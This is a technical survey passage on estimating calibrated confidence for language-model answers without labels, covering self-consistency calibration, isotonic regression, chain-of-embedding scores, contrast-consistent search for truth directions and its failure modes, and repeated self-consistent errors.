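Suppose the anchor answer to the treaty question is 1648, and the model gives that year on 70% of runs. B is then like one toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and that 70% is the anchor's self-consistency, S. A single value of B gives very little information about S for this question, but the average of B over many questions is a good estimate of their average self-consistency.

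Spreading the samples over many questions can be better than measuring a few questions precisely. Suppose self-consistency has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.05 across a large group of questions with similar scores. With 400 answers in total, taking 200 questions and repeating each once estimates the group's mean with a standard error of 0.03. Taking 20 questions and repeating each 19 times gives a standard error of 0.05, because 20 questions are a small sample of the group, however precisely each is measured.

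To use the tosses for calibration, the method needs a score U for each anchor, such as its average token probability. Write E[B | U] for the average of B among answers with the same score. For a given question and anchor, the average of B over possible second answers is S, by definition. Averaging over all the questions and anchors that share a score gives

E[B | U] = E[ E[B | question, anchor] | U ] = E[S | U].

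So a function fitted to the 0s and 1s estimates average self-consistency at each score, even though nobody has measured S for any question. The first step requires U to depend only on the question and the anchor. If U also depended on the second answer, B would no longer be a fresh toss and the equation would fail.

The score can also be learned. Zollo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the anchor's last token to predict whether the second answer would match. They used log loss, which is lowest when the prediction equals the average self-consistency of answers with that hidden state. Extra repeats for each training question are optional.

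The last step is isotonic regression on a separate set of answer pairs, with the values of B in place of labels. If five anchors in increasing order of score have B = 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the regression averages the second and third values, which are out of order, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With so few pairs, the fitted values of 0 and 1 at the ends are not reliable estimates. A new answer gets the fitted value of the nearest score in the set.

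Calibration depends heavily on keeping this set separate. When Zollo and colleagues trained the logistic regression on all the questions and skipped the isotonic step, average ECE roughly doubled. Probes trained directly on measured agreement rates, without a separate recalibration step, also had a higher ECE than BASC, even with ten times as many answers.

### What the guarantee covers

*An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that isotonic regression becomes calibrated on new data as the number of fitting examples n grows. For any yes-or-no outcome and any score, its ECE shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6) √(log n), up to a constant. The proof relies on isotonic regression producing at most about 0.88 n^(2/3) different output values from 0s and 1s, so on average many examples share each value when n is large. Platt scaling cannot have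 such a general guarantee, because it gives every different score its own output.

The theorem applies to B because B is a yes-or-no outcome, and by the equation above, the result also holds for self-consistency. It holds even if the score contains no information about agreement. In that case, isotonic regression will give nearly every answer the average agreement rate, which is calibrated to agreement but useless for ranking answers.

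Correctness is a different matter. Let C be the final confidence, and let Z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Adding and subtracting self-consistency gives

E[Z | C] − C = (E[S | C] − C) + E[Z − S | C],

and since the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes,

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

The left side is the calibration error for correctness at confidence C. The guarantee covers only the first term on the right, the error in predicting agreement. The second term is the size of the proxy gap, which more unlabelled data can't reduce. In the 1,000-question example, the first term was zero and the whole error came from the second.

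The guarantee is also very loose. Zollo and colleagues used 200 questions for the isotonic step when they learned a score, and 400 when they used token probabilities. For these sizes, the explicit inequality in the proof by Rossellini and colleagues gives bounds on the ECE, holding with 95% probability, of about 12 and 10. An ECE can't exceed 1, so these bounds rule out no possible value. Even if the fitted function had a single output value, the bound for 200 questions would be 1.7. With the worst-case number of output values, the bound falls below 1 only with more than a billion questions.

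Rossellini and colleagues believe their result is loose and expect a faster rate, n^(−1/3), when the true probability rises steadily with the score. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight for their experiments. The theorem shows that the method improves as data accumulate, but the evidence for using it with a few hundred questions comes from experiments.

### Results on 36 combinations of model and dataset

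Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered two sets of mathematics problems, and six also answered three sets of science, trivia and general knowledge questions, which makes 36 combinations of model and dataset. They used 400 of each dataset's 1,000 questions for fitting and 600 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Fitting used two answers per question, or 800 in total.

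| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with learned score, 2 answers per training question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC with learned score, 5 answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Self-consistency from 100 samples at test time | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
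| Same two steps trained on labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

The probe trained on labels has the best ECE, and BASC on token probability comes closest to it. Drawing 100 samples at test time gives clearly better Brier scores and AUROC than any other method, including that probe. BASC with a learned score beats raw token probability on all three measures, but its AUROC of about 0.7 is a modest improvement. A tool that has to pick out the few wrong answers among many right ones would still benefit from repeated sampling.

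Predicted self-consistency has a lower ECE than self-consistency itself. One likely reason is that the predictions are less spread out. Each confidence level then mixes answers with high and low agreement, and if the model is overconfident on some and underconfident on others, the errors partly cancel. Errors don't cancel this way in the Brier score, which is much better for self-consistency measured from the 100 samples.

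The averages also combine very different results for mathematics and other questions. In mathematics, self-consistency from 100 samples had an ECE of 0.037, almost the same as the 0.038 achieved with labels. On the other questions, self-consistency had an ECE of 0.144, compared with 0.064 with labels. BASC with a learned score and two answers had an ECE of 0.046 in mathematics and 0.119 elsewhere. Agreement is a good substitute for correctness on these mathematics problems but a much weaker one on factual questions, where a model can repeat the same wrong name or date on every run. Some of the gap may come from the marking, because the researchers counted a factual answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong.

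The ECEs of the simpler methods, token probability and stated confidence, rise sharply on the combinations where the model is often wrong, while BASC's stays comparatively stable. This comparison is useful because a method that always gives high confidence looks well calibrated on easy questions.

Zollo and colleagues also tried taking confidence from the base model, the approach that worked for ordinary assistants in the BaseCal experiments. It failed for all five Qwen3 reasoning models. When they used the base model's average token probability over the whole response as the confidence score, AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Long chains of reasoning may be too unlike the text that the base model learned to predict.

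### New languages and subjects

The guarantee assumes that the fitting questions come from the same distribution as the questions in use. Zollo and colleagues tested cases where the distributions differ. They fitted on some languages and tested on others (for example, separating Romance languages from the rest), and they fitted and tested on different datasets within mathematics and within factual questions. The table gives the average ECE.

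| Method | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New factual dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with learned score, 2 answers | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Self-consistency from 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

BASC with a learned score had the lowest average ECE of the single-answer methods under all three kinds of shift. But in mathematics its ECE was about twice as high as without a shift, and only slightly lower than that of raw token probability. BASC on token probability had the lowest ECE of the label-free methods when the data matched, but in mathematics it did worse than token probability with no recalibration. The relationship between token probability and agreement seems to vary between datasets, so a function fitted on one can give poorly calibrated confidence on another.

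Builders who know that their questions have changed can refit without labels by collecting a few hundred new questions, having the model answer each one twice, and repeating the isotonic step. This restores calibration to agreement. If the proxy gap has also changed, the refitted confidence can still be miscalibrated for correctness, and the new data can't be used to detect this.

The same study simulated selective prediction by having the system abstain on its least confident answers, at rates from 5% to 90%. BASC with a learned score gave higher accuracy on the remaining answers than token probability or stated confidence. With stated confidence, accuracy stopped improving once the system abstained on about half the questions. BASC's average confidence was also much closer to actual accuracy, for both kept and rejected answers. A manager could therefore estimate roughly how many errors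 would remain at each cut-off, at least on questions like those used for fitting.

### Whether the probe needs the model's own activations

Zollo and colleagues got practically the same ECE and AUROC whether they trained the probe on the answering model's own hidden states or on Gemma-3-4B-it's representation of the text. The Brier score was 0.159 in both cases. It is therefore unclear what these probes learn.

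If the probe were using information about the model's uncertainty that is found only in the model's own hidden states, the probe trained on those states should have predicted agreement better than the other probe. The simplest explanation for the tie is that both probes rely on what is visible in the text, such as the difficulty of the question, the kind of answer it calls for, and hesitation in the reasoning. Reasoning models write long responses that contain plenty of such evidence. On the factual questions, the Qwen3 models' responses averaged between 530 and 1,740 tokens.

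The hidden states may still contain more information, because both probes were linear and each was trained on only 200 questions. Agreement among 100 samples ranked answers far better than either probe did (0.836), so both probes missed a lot of information about correctness. A better probe might find some of it in the model's own activations. The experiment is also weak evidence about models that answer in a few words, because their answers give another model less text to use.

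The same doubt applies to semantic entropy probes. Kossen and colleagues showed that the predicted entropy falls when the question comes with a passage containing the answer, but another model reading the same prompt could also tell that the question had become easy. Builders can check this on their own data by training one probe on the answering model's hidden states and another on a second model's embeddings. If both probes perform equally well, the second is usually more practical because it also works when the answering model is closed.

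### A score from one pass with no training

Chain-of-embedding requires no training. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examine how the hidden state changes from layer to layer while the model produces a single answer. At each layer, they average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, which gives a chain of vectors h₀, h₁, …, h_L, from the input embedding to the last of the L layers.

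For each step in the chain, they compute the distance M between the two vectors and the angle A between them. They divide these by the distance and angle between the two ends of the chain, so that answers whose start and end lie far apart don't automatically get larger values. The simpler of their two scores is the average of the difference:

score = (1/L) Σ [ M(h_l, h_{l+1}) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(h_l, h_{l+1}) / A(h₀, h_L) ]

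A higher score is meant to indicate a correct answer. For example, take a two-dimensional chain from (2, 0) through (2, 2) to (0, 2). Each step has length 2 and changes the vector's direction by 45 degrees. The first and last vectors are 2.83 apart and differ in direction by 90 degrees, so the score is 2/2.83 − 45/90 = 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21. If the middle point moves to (4, 4), the angles stay the same but each step lengthens to 4.47, and the score rises to 1.58 − 0.50 = 1.08.

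The formula is based on tests with Qwen2-7B, in which correct answers had longer paths and smaller changes of angle than incorrect ones. The researchers compare long detours to slow, deliberate thinking in humans, but this is only an analogy. They needed labels to find the pattern, and the four datasets they used were among the six on which they later tested the method. A new user can compute the score without labels, but has to trust that the pattern holds for a different model and task.

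On mathematics, the simple score had an AUROC of 0.757 with Qwen2-7B. With the older Qwen1.5-7B, its AUROC was only 0.384, so it mostly ranked wrong answers above right ones. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to unusually large values of one component, which outweigh the other. Their second score treats each step as a point in the complex plane, with M as its distance from the origin and A as its angle. It averages these points and takes the average's distance from the origin. With Qwen1.5-7B, this score had an AUROC of 0.772 on mathematics.

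Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the second score had an average AUROC of 0.752 in mathematics and between 0.635 and 0.650 in reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. The best of ten other label-free methods in each area averaged 0.661 in mathematics and between 0.552 and 0.593 in the other areas. EigenScore, one of the ten, averaged between 0.479 and 0.593, far below the figures its developers reported. The comparison did not include semantic entropy or trained probes, and all the models are from 2024 or earlier.

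Like EigenScore, the chain-of-embedding score has no natural scale, so it can't serve as a probability until it is recalibrated. BASC's isotonic step could do this without labels because it accepts any score computed from the question and the anchor, though Zollo and colleagues didn't test this combination. If a model's wrong answers generally scored higher than its right ones, as they did for Qwen1.5-7B, agreement would probably tend to fall as the score rose, and the builder could see this in the unlabelled pairs before relying on the score.

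## Finding a truth direction from statements and their negations

Checking whether a model's answers agree can't reveal an error that the model repeats on every run. Another label-free approach looks for a signal of truth in the model's hidden states. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. If a model represents truth as a direction in its hidden states, a statement and its negation should lie on opposite sides along that direction. Searching for directions with this property might therefore find the truth direction without labels.

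Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wanted to recover correct answers even when a model's text is false, for instance because it imitates common misconceptions. CCS outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a statement is true. Before using CCS in a decision-support tool, a builder needs to know whether that number is calibrated and whether the direction it finds represents truth, and the evidence on both points is discouraging.

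### How contrast-consistent search works

The user first turns each question into a contrast pair by writing it once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. To score a free-form answer, the user can ask whether it is correct and write out both replies. The user then runs the model on both texts and stores the hidden state at the last token of each.

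The most obvious difference between the two hidden states comes from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the user subtracts the average yes-state from every yes-state and the average no-state from every no-state. Suppose ending in "Yes" contributes 10 along one direction and "No" contributes −10, while a true statement adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. The yes-statements then have values of 11 or 9, and the no-statements −9 or −11. If yes is the right answer to half the questions, the averages are 10 and −10. Subtracting them leaves 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

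Next comes a linear probe of the same form as Kale's, p = σ(θ·h + b), where h is now the normalised hidden state and θ holds the weights. Call its output p⁺ for the yes-statement and p⁻ for the no-statement. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement and its negation, so Burns and colleagues added a second term, the confidence loss, which is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero.

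| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes. They may differ slightly, so the method averages them. If p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75.

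The loss does not determine which end of the direction means true. It is zero for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a probe that gets every answer backwards fits as well as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This requires labels, and it means that the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. They also describe a way to choose without labels in principle. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one of them must be true and the other false, so "A and B" is false. The group that contains "A and B" is then the false one, provided that the model can handle such combinations. Using a few labels is simpler. If a probe is right 71% of the time, a majority vote over nine labelled questions picks the correct end about 91% of the time.

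### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all released by 2021, on ten datasets. The datasets covered film and product reviews, topic classification, logical entailment, story completion, common sense, and questions about a passage. They balanced the two answers in every dataset and trained each probe ten times, keeping the run with the lowest loss. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

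CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Asking the model directly and taking the more probable answer gave 62.8%, or 67.2% with calibrated zero-shot. "Calibrated" here means only that the researchers shifted the threshold until half the answers were yes. Most of CCS's advantage over calibrated zero-shot came from two models, T5 (71.5% against 58.8%) and GPT-J (61.7% against 56.0%), and CCS did slightly worse on RoBERTa. CCS's accuracy varied about half as much as calibrated zero-shot's between differently worded prompts.

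In another test, the researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For UnifiedQA, the model most affected, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This may not mean that the hidden states kept knowledge while the model was misled, because correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. The prefix may have lowered accuracy by being unusual rather than by being false. The result also depended on which part of the network the probe used. With hidden states from the part that produces the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

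The accuracy of a simpler variant casts doubt on the logic behind the method. The variant subtracts each no-state from its yes-state and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The sign of each difference along that direction gives the answer. This variant was 70.1% accurate without a consistency or confidence loss, so nearly all the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalisation.

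### Why the output is not a calibrated probability

All these results are accuracies, and Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities as future work. Training with the CCS loss will probably produce poor calibration. Suppose yes is correct for 70% of questions like the one being asked, so the right credence in yes is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 1 has a worse one, 0.30. But the CCS loss is 0.09 for the pair (0.7, 0.3) and 0 for (1, 0), so training favours certainty whether or not the evidence justifies it.

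The probe's confidence depends on the size of its weights. Suppose the two hidden states in a pair are exact opposites and b is zero. The two probabilities then always sum to 1, and multiplying all the weights by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. If θ·h is 0.85, the probability is 0.70. Doubling the weights raises it to 0.85, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.99, although the direction and all the yes-or-no answers stay the same. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also notes that only the magnitude of the weights affects a linear CCS probe's confidence. No finite weights reach zero loss, so the final confidence depends on the learning rate and on when training stopped.

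The outputs can also understate how likely the probe is to be right. Fry and colleagues changed the training objective in 2023 and obtained higher accuracy from probes whose outputs clustered around 0.5. An output near 0.5 or near 1 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

Recalibration could correct the scale, but it takes labels from the task. Platt scaling suits this case because its parameter a can shrink or enlarge the scores and, if negative, reverse the direction, so the same labels settle which end means true. Isotonic regression can't reverse a score, so it needs the right end first. If the direction has nothing to do with truth, either function will give nearly every answer the base rate, which is calibrated but can't rank answers. (BASC's unlabelled pairs could also rescale the score, but they would calibrate it to agreement, which is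 the quantity CCS was supposed to improve on.)

*Does It Know?* describes uncertainty-detecting CCS, an extension that uses unlabelled data to train a probe with three classes: true, false and uncertain. Setting aside the statements classed as uncertain improved accuracy on the rest across several models and tasks. To test the method, the researchers built a dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles. Facts from after a model's training data ended should mostly be classed as uncertain, because the model can't have learned them. The extension helps with selective prediction, but it doesn't give a probability, and the uncertain class doesn't distinguish a credence of 0.4 from one of 0.7.

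### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

A badly scaled score could still be useful if it tracked truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss doesn't ensure this. Let h(q) be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, for example whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The consistency loss is then

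[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0,

and the confidence loss is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. The average prediction is h(q). A probe that reports whether the number of letters is even thus has the lowest possible loss.

A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly certain. Take any probe and any set of answers you like, and replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on every question where the two disagree. The new probe gives exactly the answers you chose. Its loss is unchanged, at least for a symmetrical version of the loss that also counts an output near 1 as confident. (The original counts only outputs near 0, which is why 0.4 for both statements scored better than 0.5 in the table above.)

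Both theorems concern which probes can have a low loss. Training still can't find a linear probe for the number of letters if that number can't be read linearly from the hidden states. The feature that training does find depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and the theorems give no reason to expect that feature to be truth. They also mean that a low loss can't be used to check, without labels, that the probe has worked.

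Experiments show that this happens in practice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used three models, the largest being Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each test. For film reviews, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free methods classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but their accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50% on the changed prompts. PCA and a simple clustering method separated Banana from Shed instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes that did this differed from those that didn't only in their random starting weights.

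No real dataset is likely to contain such a feature, so the next test used something more natural, a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The prompt described Alice as an expert, but the researchers chose her opinion at random. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a clear effect. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the information was in the hidden states, but it wasn't what the label-free methods picked out. (The probe may not represent anything as elaborate as Alice's beliefs. It might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in her opinion.)

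This matters for decision support because people often include their own guess in a question, or quote a colleague or a document. A probe that tracks agreement with the stated opinion would give high confidence to an answer that repeats a mistake from the question.

In a subtler version, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on the text in question. It only showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers on company texts, while PCA stayed accurate. This result seems fragile, since Laurito, Maiya and colleagues couldn't reproduce it on three other models (*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, 2024).

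Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla's hidden states gave poor results with a plain prompt and better ones when the prompt asked for questions to be taken literally. Someone without labels could not have known which prompt to use.

### Removing distracting features

Laurito and colleagues explain why CCS and PCA behave so similarly. Let X and Y be the values of the yes-state and the no-state along some direction. After normalisation both have a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is

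E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The directions that give a low CCS loss are therefore roughly those along which the pairs differ most, which PCA searches for directly.

Although "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair and ought to cancel out, Laurito and colleagues suggest that it still matters because models also represent combinations of features. For example, a feature could be true when exactly one of two conditions holds: the stated sentiment is positive, or the added word is "Banana". In a Banana pair, this feature is false for the positive half and true for the negative half. In a Shed pair, it is the other way round. Like truth, the feature takes opposite values in the two halves, but the added word determines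 which half gets which value.

Their remedy, cluster normalisation, first averages the two hidden states in each pair. Truth has opposite values in the two halves, so it should cancel in the average, while the added word remains. An algorithm then sorts the averages into clusters, and the user subtracts the means within each cluster. In a cluster of Banana pairs, the combined feature has the same value for every positive half, so subtracting their mean removes it.

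In the random-word experiment with Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the PCA variant from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained on labels reached 0.94. However, if the algorithm put positive reviews in one cluster and negative reviews in another, every positive half within a cluster would have the same truth value, and the subtraction would remove the truth signal as well. Laurito and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model is simulating.

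### Searching for labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) adds a stronger requirement. CCS checks each statement only against its negation, while ICM looks for a set of true-or-false labels for the whole dataset that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse a close relative of this objective. The coherence of a set of labels a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on is

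log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where P is the probability the model gives to each label after seeing the earlier ones as examples. ICM itself predicts each label from all the others, not only from the earlier ones.

Suppose the model gives the first label a probability of 0.6. If the next two labels follow the same pattern, it might give each of them 0.9, for a coherence of −1.0. If they break the pattern, it might give them 0.1 and 0.5, for a coherence of −5.1. A large dataset has too many combinations of labels to try them all, so Qiu and colleagues propose repeatedly redrawing one label at a time given all the others, which gradually favours coherent sets.

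Models fine-tuned on labels from ICM have matched models fine-tuned on correct labels. Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision comes from pretraining, where the model learned which answers tend to go together. In their main theorem, which covers learning from a few labels plus unlabelled data, the worst-case guarantee on accuracy is best when the model's prior expectations are closest to the process that generates the true answers. On questions where those expectations are systematically wrong, the most coherent labels may be wrong too, and checking their coherence wouldn't reveal the error.

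ICM may also find a prominent feature other than truth. For example, labels that sort political statements into left-wing and right-wing could predict each other as well as true and false labels do. ICM also outputs only labels, so it provides no calibrated confidence.

### Tests under more realistic conditions

Most of the successes came from datasets in which truth was the most prominent feature, the two answers were equally common and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without post-training.

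Their comparison included CCS, the PCA variant and a prompting method called bootstrapped few-shot, which puts the model's own answers in the prompt as examples, collects new answers and repeats. It resembles ICM and has similar accuracy but needs less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on labelled examples of a much easier task (here, deciding which of two numbers is larger) and then applies it to the hard one. For the fully label-free probes, the researchers used test labels to choose which end of the direction means true, which somewhat inflates those probes' results.

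They first added distracting features to grade-school mathematics problems in which the task was to decide which of two solutions was correct. When the prompt included a statement that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve accuracy in the professor test, which suggests that its success with random words doesn't carry over to opinions.

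Real datasets also contain competing features that nobody added on purpose. In a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, each statement had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. A confidence score based on these answers would mark statements from one political side as probably true.

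### Mostly correct training data

The second change was to the balance of the training data. If a tool is right 95% of the time, nearly all the claims in its data are true, and normalisation removes much of the signal. In the earlier example with values of 11 and 9, when every yes-statement is true, they all have the value 11, and subtracting the average leaves 0. If a share p of the claims is true, the variance along the truth direction is p(1 − p)/0.25 times its value in a balanced dataset. The ratio is 77% for a tool with an accuracy of 0.74, 19% at 0.95 and 4% at 0.99. As this variance shrinks, some other feature is more likely to have the largest variance.

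Canavan and colleagues found that this reasoning held in only one of two cases. When all the training solutions to the mathematics problems were correct, CCS and the PCA variant did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. When all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers and has no clear explanation.

In a more realistic test, the methods had to distinguish malicious sequences of ten computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers, which doesn't use those sequences, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. It reached only 0.67 with the smaller model, where CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data. Training on an easy labelled task can therefore avoid the problem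 of imbalanced data, but how well the probe transfers depends on the model.

### Questions with no definite answer

The third change is the most relevant to confidence. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They rewrote these claims so that none could be marked right or wrong. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and the political claims in between.

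To measure this, they compared the spread of the two sets of scores. Let G be the scores for mathematics and P the scores for political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

Suppose half the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1, so their variance is 1. If every political claim scores 0, the measure is 1, which is ideal. If half the political claims score 0.5 and half score −0.5, the measure is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. If half score 1 and half score −1, the measure is 0.5, and the method gives political claims the same confidence as mathematical ones.

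Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. But every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a value of 0.6 means the standard deviation of the political scores is 82% of that of the mathematics scores. So these methods were at least nearly as confident about claims with no right answer as they were about mathematics.

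Three methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the examples by source, giving one range of scores to mathematics and another to politics. Bootstrapped few-shot ranked the mathematics solutions well but gave extreme scores to many political claims. A combination of PCA directions, weighted by how well each did on the easy task, ranked the mathematics solutions poorly. A probe trained on labels did well, but it had been explicitly trained to treat political claims as undecided, with a target of 0.5.

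The behaviour of CCS is less surprising given its loss function. For a question with no answer, the right output is 0.5 for both statements, but this gives a loss of 0.25, higher than any other consistent pair of outputs. The researchers acknowledge that the test is artificial in one respect, because a probe can easily tell arithmetic from political opinion. The test also doesn't show how the methods treat a factual question that has an answer the model doesn't know, which is the more common case in decision support. Even so, good discrimination on answerable questions clearly didn't bring appropriate doubt about the others, a problem that testing on the mathematics alone would have missed.

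### What combining methods recovered

Canavan and colleagues proposed two possible improvements. The first was to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on labels for the easy task, so that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. The second was to combine 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading PCA directions, in case the truth direction was among them but was not the most prominent. They weighted each direction either by whether it agreed with the majority so far or by how well it did on the easy task.

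Combinations of PCA directions were the only methods that were not misled by political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy. But no combination did well on all three challenges, and none reached a relative confidence of 0.6. Rescaling the directions to give each equal influence made the results worse in the professor test.

### Checks that a user can run

Several checks need no labels from the task. The easiest is to train the probe from ten or more random starting points and compare the answers, after reversing directions where necessary so that they line up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reported all 50 of their probes to assess the method's robustness. On the Banana and Shed prompts, some probes followed the added word and others didn't. If probes split like this, at least one group isn't tracking truth, and the loss can't be used to identify which.

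A user can also add an opinion or an irrelevant word to the prompts at random and measure how often the probe's answers match what was added. With 200 questions, an unaffected probe should match about 43% to 57% of the time. A result well outside that range in either direction is a warning, because it is arbitrary which end of the probe's scale means "true". The opinion test matters more than the word test for any tool whose users mention what they already believe. A user can also compare the scores with properties visible without labels, such as the text's source, topic and length, which would have exposed the probe that separated mathematics from politics.

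Adding some questions with no definite answer tests for false confidence, and the relative confidence formula can then be used without labels. Trivially easy statements, such as comparisons of numbers, can show which end of the probe's scale means true. A probe that fails on these statements isn't measuring truth in general, but passing doesn't rule out failure on harder questions, as happened with the smaller Llama model on malicious commands.

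If a few labels from the task are available, the user should use some to choose which end of the direction means "true" and the rest to measure performance. Using the same labels for both can make a meaningless score look useful. For example, with ten correct and ten incorrect answers, a score unrelated to truth will have an average AUROC of about 0.61 if the user picks whichever end looks better on those answers.

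## Looking for wrong answers the model repeats with confidence

Truth directions haven't reliably caught errors that a model repeats on every run, and agreement between samples can't catch them at all. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions, and on 560 of them all ten extra samples match the original answer. Of those 560 answers, 510 are right and 50 are wrong. All 560 have a self-consistency of 1 and a semantic entropy of zero, so neither score can rank the right answers above the wrong ones. The proxy gap for this group is 510/560 − 1 = −0.09.

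A model can repeat an error because it learned something false, such as a misconception common in its training text. It can also repeat an error on a question it can answer, because something in the prompt leads it to a wrong answer. Rewording the prompt can help only if the model has the right answer available, so it matters which case a study covers.

### How well existing scores detect repeated errors

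*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated errors without separating the two cases. It counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 were all wrong and meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, larger Llama and Qwen models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size, so these errors made up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

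For each of the eight combinations of four models and two datasets, the researchers built one test set in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and another in which every wrong answer varied between samples. The table gives the average AUROC over these combinations.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.463 | 0.882 |
| Token probability | 0.563 | 0.754 |
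| P(True) | 0.664 | 0.788 |
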